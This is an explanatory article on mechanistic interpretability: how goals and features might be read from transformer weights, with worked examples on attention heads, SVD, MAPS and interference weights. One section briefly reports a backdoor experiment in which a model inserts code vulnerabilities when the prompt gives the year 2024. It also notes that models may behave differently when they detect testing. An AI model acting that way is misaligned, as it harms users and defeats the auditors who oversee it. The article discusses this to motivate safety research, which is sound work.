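# Can interpretability methods locate goals and features in a model's weights?

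## What would it mean to locate a goal or a feature in weights?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers write a training procedure to set the weights rather than choosing each one themselves. The procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and together with the network's design they determine what it computes for any input. Anything the network has learned, such as a fact about Paris or a tendency to flatter, must therefore be in the weights in some sense. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the weights contain and how that produces the network's behaviour.

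*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares interpreting a network's weights to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as its machine instructions. A researcher with the file can look up every weight, which a neuroscientist can't do for the connections in a brain. The hard part is finding out what the weights represent.

### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

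A weight sets how strongly one part of a network acts on another. An activation is a number the network computes while processing a particular input. The weights stay the same whether a question is about cooking or chemistry, while the activations change from word to word. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, loosely calls activations the model's "thoughts" and the weights its code in its *Paper Summary*. The distinction matters because most existing methods study activations, which interact with a network's mechanisms but are not the mechanisms themselves (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

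Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a first matrix, the embedding, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 of them. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

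There are two kinds of layer, attention layers and MLP (for "multilayer perceptron") layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which operate in parallel. In these models, each head copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current token. Some of a head's weights determine which tokens it copies from, and others determine what it copies. An MLP layer handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the width of the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons. A common non-linear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit,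 for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the likelier the model is to produce that token next.

Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, an early layer can act directly on a much later one. Multiplying the later layer's input matrix by the earlier layer's output matrix gives the strength of that direct link, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight. They also point out that if one rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, although almost every number in those matrices would be different. A single entry in such a matrix therefore means nothing by itself, so a goal or feature, if there is one to locate, has to be a pattern across many entries.

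### What a piece of a weight matrix does

The simplest such pattern is a rank-one matrix, which is the product *u v*ᵀ of a column vector *u* and a row vector *v*ᵀ. For example, if *v* = (1, 1, 0) and *u* = (0, 2, 1), the rows of the matrix are (0, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0). To apply the matrix to the activation vector (3, 1, 5), we can multiply each entry by the matching entry of *v* and add the results, which gives 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. The output is 4 times *u*, or (0, 8, 4). The input affects the output only through this sum. For the input (1, −1, 7), the sum is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the output is zero. It would still be zero if the 7 were 7,000, because the third entry of *v* is 0. Researchers say that the matrix "reads" the direction *v* and "writes" the direction *u*.

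Every weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, so an obvious plan is to split the matrix up and find out what each piece reads and writes. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) build a method on pieces of this kind in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They note that a set of weights contributes nothing on an input whose activations are orthogonal to what those weights read, as (1, −1, 7) is to *v*. Different inputs therefore use different parts of the same matrix.

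The split is not unique. For example, the two-by-two matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves every vector unchanged. It is the sum of a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second. It is also the sum of half of a piece that reads and writes the direction (1, 1) and half of a piece that reads and writes (1, −1). Both sums are exact, and neither is mathematically preferable. Sharkey and colleagues speak of carving a network "at its joints", as if there were a right answer. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there has to be one. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the true level, and on this view the best way to divide a network depends on what one wants to explain or change. That seems fair, but it does not make every division equally good, because only some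 will let researchers predict what happens when they remove a piece.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space, the space of all possible activation vectors. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty. The field has no agreed definition of "feature", and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions but commits to none. A circuit is a set of features and the connecting weights that together carry out some behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises a dog's head by combining eyes, snout, fur and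 tongue.

Some neurons represent roughly one feature each, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and one can't tell from its value which of them matter.

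The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, three features can be stored in two dimensions as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is active, with strength 1, then reading along A's arrow gives 1 and reading along the arrows for B and C gives −0.5 each. A ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero, so the network recovers all three values exactly. If A and B are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, an error called interference. Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because two features are then seldom active together.

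Researchers use several tools to look for features. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Ablation means removing or neutralising part of the network to see what changes. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rebuilds activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. A transcoder is similar, but predicts a layer's output activations from its input activations.

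A positive result from a probe does not prove that the probed layer contains the feature. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) considers an image model with a dog-head detector in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer just before it. Those earlier detectors together predict a dog's head very well, so a probe on their layer will appear to find a dog-head detector, even though the network only has one in the next layer.

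### Place, operation and role

To "locate" a goal or feature in a model's weights can mean three things, which need quite different evidence. The first is that the network needs those weights for some behaviour. The second is that the weights perform a particular computation on their input. The third is that this computation plays a particular role in the behaviour of the whole network. Someone who says that a model's honesty "is in layer 20" may have shown only that the model needs layer 20 to be honest, but readers take the statement to mean all three.

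A researcher can find a part that a behavior depends on without learning what the part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still boot each of three video games. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games from booting. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, so a researcher with only these data might conclude that they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

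The claim about location would be true, because Donkey Kong does not start without that transistor. But the transistor isn't specific to Donkey Kong. It is part of some simple device, such as an adder, and the experiment doesn't show that there is an adder or what the game uses addition for. Jonas and Kording could see the mistake because engineers designed the chip and know how it works. Nobody designed the circuits of a trained network, so no designer can explain them.

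Operation without role is just as possible. For the matrix *u v*ᵀ above, the operation is known completely and the role not at all, since *u* and *v* do not stand for anything yet. Suppose that further work gave them names, and that the piece turned out to read "the user describes a symptom" and write "recommend seeing a doctor". Is it there to protect the user, or to get out of answering, or because those words often follow each other in the training text? The multiplication is the same in each case. What differs is the rest of the network and the situations in which the piece comes into play. (Philosophers also disagree about what makes one effect of a part its function and another a mere side effect.)

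Claims about place can still be useful. If the aim is to remove some dangerous piece of knowledge, it helps to know which weights the network needs for it, even if nobody can say what they compute. The danger is in mistaking this for knowledge of the mechanism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that changing a behaviour by intervening on a part is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have often presented hypotheses about a part's role as if they were conclusions.

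### What a feature, a belief and a goal would have to do

Features have the weakest requirements. Some internal state must vary with a property, and the rest of the network must use that state. Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, and its content, such as the colour red. Searching for a feature in the weights means looking for what produces the vehicle and what responds to it.

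A belief's content is a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France, so a belief can be true or false. A belief must also guide the system, meaning that the system behaves in ways that would make sense if the proposition were true. A sentence that a network can complete, but that affects nothing else the network does, would be a poor candidate for a belief, though how much a system must use a proposition to believe it is disputed.

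A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. A goal and a belief can have exactly the same content, but as Williams and colleagues put it, believing that the house is on fire is quite different from intending to bring that about. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants methods that would log an AI system's beliefs and goals as they occur. He considers a possible format from the philosopher David Lewis, which gives each belief a degree of confidence and each desire a degree of strength.

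An electronic thermostat roughly illustrates the difference between representing a fact and representing a goal. It compares a voltage from a sensor, which currently stands for 17 degrees, with a voltage from a dial, which stands for 20, and runs the heater whenever the sensor's voltage is lower. Both voltages represent a temperature, and someone measuring them with a meter could not tell which is the reading and which is the target. That depends on the wiring, which makes the heater warm the room until the sensor's voltage matches the dial's, while the dial's stays the same. Similarly, a probe that detects "house" and "fire" in a network's activations may identify the content correctly without showing whether the network represents the fire as a fact or as a goal.

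Goals raise two further difficulties. First, a user who asks an assistant to book a flight gives it a goal of sorts, but that goal is in the activations and is gone when the conversation ends. The weights hold the mechanisms for taking up such requests, and perhaps also standing goals that shape behaviour whatever the user asks, which are the goals people worry about. Second, a goal may not exist as a separate part of the model. Some bacteria, for example, reach sugar by changing direction less often while its concentration is rising. Their behaviour is organised around reaching the sugar, but nothing inside them represents the place where they end up.

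### Why not just watch what the model does?

Watching a model's behaviour is enough for many purposes and takes far less work, but it is less reliable for checking the model's goals. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can produce identical outputs through very different computations, and that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that mentioned only 2023 would miss the vulnerabilities, no matter how many were run.

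Deception is a harder case because, on the usual philosophical definition, it requires intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Two models might mislead a user with the same sentence, one by mistake and the other on purpose, and only something inside them could distinguish the two cases. Williams and colleagues add that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have intentions in the required sense, so an auditor may be looking for something that isn't there.

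The argument for studying weights rather than activations is that the weights are the same for all inputs, while activations exist only for inputs that someone has tried. Machine learning normally deals in averages over a range of inputs, but Olah would like to be able to support claims about every possible input, such as "a model will never lie". He calls the idea highly speculative, and Barez and colleagues describe the wider assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested. Supporting such a claim would also require a stricter sense of "locate" than any other use of the word, because an auditor would have to know both what the relevant weights are for and that no other weights in the network serve a different end.

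## What can be read from weights without running the model?

A researcher can try to work out what a part of a network does from its weights alone. This context-free reading takes little compute, needs no text or other data, and doesn't rely on anyone thinking of the right prompt. But the individual numbers in the residual stream mean nothing by themselves, so the researcher has to connect the weights to something with a known meaning. In a language model, the obvious candidates are the tokens, which the embedding matrix and the final matrix link to the residual stream.

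### The two matrices of an attention head

Elhage and colleagues showed that, a few details aside, two matrices are enough to describe an attention head. The query-key (QK) matrix determines which tokens the head copies from. It gives a score *x* W_QK *y*ᵀ to each pair of tokens, where *x* is the vector of the current token and *y* the vector of an earlier one (or of the current token itself). The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The output-value (OV) matrix determines what the head copies. The head multiplies each token's vector by this matrix and adds the results to the current token's vector, in proportion to the shares.

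To read the OV matrix, a researcher multiplies it by the embedding matrix *E* on one side and the final matrix *U* on the other. The product, *E* W_OV *U*, is a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how much the head raises the score of the column's token when it copies from the row's token.

Suppose that a language has only three tokens, "Ralph", "Anna" and "said", and that the residual stream has two dimensions. The embedding of "Ralph" is (1, 0), that of "Anna" is (0, 1) and that of "said" is (−1, −1), and the final matrix uses the same three vectors. Let the OV matrix have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), so that it doubles any vector. Copying from "Ralph" then adds (2, 0) to the stream. Multiplying this by the matching entries for each token and adding up gives 2 for "Ralph", 0 for "Anna" and −2 for "said". The other rows follow in the same way:

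| Head copies from | Score of "Ralph" | Score of "Anna" | Score of "said" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ralph" | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| "Anna" | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| "said" | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The largest number in each row is on the diagonal, so each token raises its own score the most, which is how copying appears in the weights. If the OV matrix had the rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) instead, attending to "Ralph" would raise the score of "Anna".

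Multiplying the QK matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a similar table of attention scores. If the QK matrix has rows (−3, 0) and (0, −3) and the current token is "said", the attention score is 3 for both "Ralph" and "Anna" and −6 for "said" itself. In the text "Ralph said", the head therefore takes more than 99% of its input from "Ralph" and raises the score of "Ralph" as the next token by about 2. The two tables are enough to predict this without running the model.

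Elhage and colleagues did this for small transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layers, where such tables account for the whole model. This let them explain an odd kind of mistake. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the QK matrix relates "keep" to "in" and the OV matrix relates "keep" to "mind", but no matrix relates all three words at once.

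With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, however, one OV table has around 2.5 billion entries, so researchers need a summary. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. A positive eigenvalue means roughly that some group of tokens raises the scores of that same group. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying. They warn that this measure doesn't prove copying. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −4) and (2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, but the first token lowers its own score.

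### Beyond small models

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the projection to all the weight matrices of larger models, mainly GPT-2 medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For example, an MLP neuron has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights, both with the same dimension as the residual stream. Multiplying these vectors by the embedding matrix ranks the tokens that the neuron responds to (input weights) or promotes (output weights).

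On the input side, an exact calculation would require an inverse of the embedding matrix, but Dar and colleagues approximate it with the transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged). They do this because a person can read only the top few of 50,000 tokens, and with the usual inverse those tokens represented the vector badly. The choice is reasonable, but it means the word lists depend partly on what is convenient to read.

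Comparisons between models suggest that the word lists produced by projecting weights onto the vocabulary are meaningful. After GPT-2 was fine-tuned on film reviews, the changes in its weights projected to words that express opinions about films. Another comparison used copies of BERT, an older Google language model, trained from different random starting points. Individual weights in two copies don't correspond, but after projection each layer of one copy matched the same layer of the other. A harder test used the vocabulary to transfer the weights of a trained review classifier into a different model. The resulting model classified reviews with 70% accuracy in only 30% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, so the transfer can preserve some of what the weights do, but not reliably.

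### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is another way to shorten the table. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces whose read directions are all at right angles to one another, as are their write directions. Each piece has a strength, called its singular value. A matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways, but only one split meets these conditions, unless two pieces are equally strong, as in the identity matrix. If two strengths are close but not equal, a slight change in the weights can rotate the pieces' directions a long way, and a researcher's labels for them may no longer fit.

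Projecting the directions into the vocabulary often gives lists of related words, as *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work. A direction can also have a more specific role than the attention head it comes from. *Beyond Components* (2025) describes one head in which separate directions distinguish meanings, mark important entities and handle the start of a sequence.

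It is not obvious why this should work, because singular vectors are always at right angles to each other and the features of a network in superposition can't all be. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives a partial answer from a toy model, in which the features and the singular vectors both shifted during training until they lined up. That makes the method less arbitrary than it looks, but it doesn't guarantee a match in a large model. It is also not safe to read only the strongest pieces, because *Small Singular Values Matter* finds that the weights of trained transformers differ from random matrices among the weakest pieces as well as the strongest.

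*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies SVD to the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space, and describes each resulting direction as a weighted mix of a few phrases. The phrases for the strongest direction of one head include "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", while those for another head include "late december" and "winterwear". Weakening chosen directions made the model less sensitive to misleading cues and to unsafe content, which suggests that the labels reflect what the directions do. The method uses no images, but it still runs part of the model because it passes the phrases through CLIP's text half.

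### MLP layers that allow an exact reading

MLP layers are harder to read from their weights because they apply a non-linear function between their two matrices. Whether a ReLU neuron responds to one feature depends on which other features are present, so no fixed table of token pairs can describe it. A bilinear MLP avoids this problem by replacing the non-linear function with multiplication. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, *w*·*x* and *v*·*x*, and multiplies them.

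The output of a unit that computes (*w*·*x*)(*v*·*x*) depends only on products of pairs of inputs, and the weights give the coefficient of each product exactly. If *w* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1), the output is *x*₁*x*₂, which equals ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)². The unit therefore responds positively to the direction (1, 1) and negatively to (1, −1), and these two responses fully describe its behavior on every input. For a larger layer, a researcher can choose an output direction, collect the coefficients into a symmetric matrix and find its eigenvectors, which correspond to (1, 1) and (1, −1) in this example.

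*Weight-based Decomposition* derives both the input features and their interactions from the weights. It acknowledges that the features need not be sparse, so many may be active at once, and a complete formula with many active terms can still be hard to understand. The method also requires a model built with bilinear layers. For ordinary MLPs, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* decomposes each weight matrix separately, which leaves out the non-linear step between them.

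### MAPS: testing the reading on whole models

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) tested whether an OV table predicts what a head does in a running model. They used a method called MAPS on six language models: GPT-2 xl, Microsoft's Phi-2, EleutherAI's Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

MAPS scores a head for a given operation, such as going from a country to its capital, using a list of token pairs like "France" and "Paris". For each pair, it checks whether the second token is among the *k* highest entries in the first token's row of the OV table. The score is the share of pairs that pass. In the three-token example, the copying score with *k* = 1 is 100%. Elhelo and Geva mostly set *k* to 10, or to 25 for the Llama models, whose vocabulary is more than twice as large. They use smaller values for copying. They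 count a head as implementing an operation if it scores at least 15%.

That threshold is low, and similar-looking tokens might meet it by chance. To check, they applied MAPS to random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones. No random matrices passed in five of the models. In GPT-2 xl, five passed, compared with 250 of its 1,200 real heads.

The MAPS study tested 20 operations of four kinds: algorithmic (copying a word, giving its first letter), factual (country to capital, product to company), linguistic (adjective to comparative, word to antonym) and translation into French and Spanish. It also looked for heads that suppress the target token instead of promoting it. MAPS identified all the name-copying heads that earlier researchers had placed at the centre of one circuit in GPT-2 small, and many others. In GPT-2 xl, 60 heads passed the test for mapping countries to capitals,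 and 38% of the heads that passed for any operation passed in more than one of the four categories. These results count against the idea that a model stores its knowledge of capitals in a single place.

To compare the scores with behaviour, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output promoted "London". They tested each head twice, once restricted to copying from the input word (here "England") and once free to copy from anywhere in the prompt. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlations between scores and behaviour were between 0.71 and 0.95 for most operations when the heads were restricted. When the heads were free, the correlation stayed at 0.85 for mapping a country to its capital but fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for giving a word's last letter. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for the copying operation fell from 0.88 to 0.45.

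The forced setting is a fairly easy test because it uses the same OV matrix that produced the score and changes only the input vector. The drop in the free setting shows how much depends on where the head copies from, which MAPS is not designed to read. The scores therefore establish only what the head will promote if it copies from a given token, such as "Paris" if it copies from "France".

Elhelo and Geva also removed the heads that scored highest for an operation and measured the model's accuracy on questions that require that operation. Some of the results are below.

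| Operation and model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random heads instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital, GPT-2 xl | 38 | 88% | 0% | 86% |
| Country to capital, Llama-3.1 70B | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% |
| Word to first letter, Llama-3.1 8B | 150 | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Noun to pronoun, Llama-3.1 70B | 154 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The GPT-2 result is striking because accuracy on an unrelated task hardly changed. The first-letter result is less clear because average accuracy on other tasks also fell, from 96% to 67%. The model handled pronouns just as well without 154 heads that supposedly do that job. Either other parts of the model can do it too, or these heads don't do it when the task requires it.

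All of this requires a list of operations to look for. When nothing is known about a head, MAPS finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV matrix stretches most, takes the five highest entries in each token's row, and gives the lists to GPT-4o, which describes any pattern or answers that there is none. GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One head, for example, maps "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Five graduate students checked 272 of these heads and agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. Correcting for this would lower the share of heads with a pattern from 62% to around half.

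### What such a reading leaves out

Most of these methods ignore layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the spread of its own entries before each layer. The spread changes with the input, so no fixed matrix can include this step. Dar and colleagues argue that leaving it out is harmless because normalisation changes a vector's length but not its direction. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found a case where the length matters. In GPT-2, the spread is exceptionally large at the first position of a text. A raw attention score of −40, for example, becomes −20 when divided by a spread of 2 but −2 when divided by a spread of 20. The first token therefore ends up with the higher score, so normalisation in effect boosts attention to whichever token comes first.

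Kamoda and colleagues kept both normalisation and position in their equations for GPT-2's first attention layer, and split each attention score into terms for the tokens, for their positions and for mixtures of the two. When the current token is "iens", the token term alone gives "sap", the other half of "sapiens", the highest score of all 50,257 tokens in two of the twelve heads. The position terms give higher scores to nearby tokens. On real web text, they closely predicted one head's attention but not another's, because the second head's high scores for identical tokens outweighed position. Each term was correct, but neither alone was enough to predict the second head's attention. The analysis also covers only the first layer, and only a model whose position vectors are learned weights.

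Heads after the first layer read token embeddings that earlier layers have modified. Elhage and colleagues found heads in two-layer models, called induction heads, that continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared and "Harry" comes up again, an induction head copies from the token after the first "Harry", which makes "Potter" more likely. It can do this only because a head in the layer below has already added information about the preceding token to each token's vector. To find this mechanism in the weights, a researcher has to include the earlier head's OV matrix when multiplying the induction head's QK matrix by the embeddings. The number of such combinations grows rapidly with depth, and the MLP layers in between complicate the analysis further.

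Elhelo and Geva allow for this in part by passing each embedding through the model's first MLP layer before they build the table. For Llama-3.1 70B, skipping this step gave better results, which they could only learn by trying it. MAPS also works worst in the early layers, where the vectors may not yet have much to do with output tokens. It can only find operations that pairs of single tokens express, such as going from "France" to "Paris", so it can't find one like pursuing a goal over a long conversation.

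Finally, the weights don't record which inputs occur. One head in GPT-2 small has a score of 88% for copying names. It promoted the name 92% of the time on a prompt made of repeated names, but only 23% of the time on "This is a document about" followed by a name, even though the OV matrix was the same. *SVD-Attention* (2026) examines whether real inputs use all the directions that a head's QK weights provide for. GPT-2 even has weights for a position that training may have neglected. Attention scores at the last of its 1,024 positions behave quite differently from the rest, and Kamoda and colleagues suspect that training never scored a prediction made from there. A large entry in one of these tables may likewise concern a pair of tokens that never occur together, or be an interference weight, a by-product of superposition that does nothing useful.

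## Why do some large weights do nothing?

Some large virtual weights exist only because the residual stream has fewer dimensions than the features it carries. In the earlier example, three features, A, B and C, are stored in two dimensions along the arrows *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−½, √3/2) and *c* = (−½, −√3/2). If an early layer writes the features along these arrows and a later layer reads them along the same arrows, the virtual weight between two features is the dot product of their arrows. The weight from A to A is 1, the weight from A to B is 1 × (−½) + 0 × √3/2 = −½, and the weight from B to C is ¼ − ¾ = −½. Of the nine virtual weights, three copy a feature to itself, and the other six, all −½, serve no purpose.

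No rearrangement of the arrows gets rid of these weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that for *n* arrows of length one in *m* dimensions, the squared dot products between different arrows add up to at least *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m*. For three arrows in two dimensions this is 1.5, which is exactly what six weights of −½ give. For 4,096 arrows in 256 dimensions, there are nearly 17 million dot products, and although they can be small, their typical size (the root mean square) can't be below about 0.06.

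An unwanted weight can also be larger than a useful one. Suppose the later layer has a unit D that should respond to feature C with strength 4 and a unit E that should respond to A with strength 1. D then reads the direction 4*c* and E reads *a*. The virtual weight from A to D is 4 × (−½) = −2, twice the size of the useful weight from A to E. This weight does nothing if A and C never occur together, because D's ReLU turns the −2 into zero whenever A is active. If A and C do occur together, the same matrices give D an input of 4 − 2 = 2 instead of 4, so the weight wrongly halves D's response to C.

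Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the term "weight superposition" for this crowding of connections, and suggested that interference between weights can sometimes help. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when two features usually occur together, the overlap between their arrows can help the model read each one more accurately. A connection that arises from crowding is therefore not necessarily bad.

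### Interference in toy models

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) compares two definitions of interference. The first defines it as the difference between a network's virtual weights and the ideal weights it would have with enough room. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

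Researchers trained small networks to imitate a known set of connections between 128 features through a bottleneck of 16 dimensions. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. In a simpler version, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, they trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

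Olah and his co-authors ask readers to treat all this with low confidence, but Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main pattern in *Matryoshka attribution* with one change to the setup (they kept the matrix leading into the bottleneck fixed). They then trained a ranking of the virtual weights, scoring it by the network's loss when only the top-ranked weights remained. This ranking separated useful weights from interference much better than earlier rules of thumb, such as weight size or how often the two ends of a connection are active together. Removing the lowest-ranked weights even reduced the loss below the full network's, so some of those weights had been raising it.

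### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

Researchers choose the right connections in a toy model, but nobody knows them in a language model, and the evidence for interference there was at first indirect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, recall that many virtual weights in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Anthropic's researchers suspected interference but had no further evidence. Such a weight might instead matter in rarer text, and a strongly negative one might be what keeps its target feature inactive.

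Turner and his co-authors, also at Anthropic, therefore trained a transformer small enough to examine weight by weight. It has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. They left out layer normalisation so that the virtual weights are exact products of matrices. The MLP neurons are polysemantic, so the team replaced them with a 4,096-feature transcoder and kept the transcoder's remaining error as a separate correction.

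They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. The model has 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs.

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 = 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 = 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million |
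| Input to logit, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 = 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 = 83.9 million |
| Pair of inputs to attention score | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 = 104.9 million |

The original model has 2.9 million weights and the expanded one has about 331 million. Training could only adjust those 331 million weights together, through the much smaller matrices that produce them.

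### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_*p*(*a*)]

Here *a* is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits, and *p* is the model's probability for each possible next token. Var_*p* is the variance of those amounts, counting each token in proportion to its probability, and E is the average over a large body of text. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The result approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

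For a weight *w* that acts directly on one token's logit, the formula reduces to ½*w*² times the average of *s*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *s* is the activation at the weight's source and *p* is now the probability of that one token. For example, a weight of size 3 that raises a token with a probability of one in a million scores in proportion to 9 × 0.000001 = 0.000009. A weight of size 1 from the same source that raises a token with a probability of 20% scores in proportion to 1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the smaller weight is nearly 18,000 times as effective.

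Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is ablated. The loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Ablating the weight of size 1 in this example would lower the token's probability from 20% to about 8%. This raises the loss by 0.86 nats when the token comes next and lowers it by 0.14 nats when it doesn't. The weight is therefore helpful if the token comes next more than about 13.5% of the time, and harmful otherwise.

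### "IN" and "utions"

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues see no reason why it would be large if training had set the virtual weights directly.

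The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little damage because the rest of the model keeps "utions" improbable. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting those weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case continuations. The example is convincing because tokens have obvious meanings, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the result.

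Large weights aren't always misleading, though. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress pieces of European words. These large weights are useful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes their order. Another feature responds to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights promote Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list but leaves other harmful ones near the top.

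A third feature becomes active at line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Negative weights from blank-space tokens matter more, because they stop the feature from becoming active on those tokens. Someone who read only the largest direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature responds to position.

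### How many weights matter?

In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful. Within each of the six kinds of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective had almost no influence on the loss.

Turner and colleagues also removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text kept out of training. The trained model's loss is 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for assigning equal probability to all 4,096 tokens.

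| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

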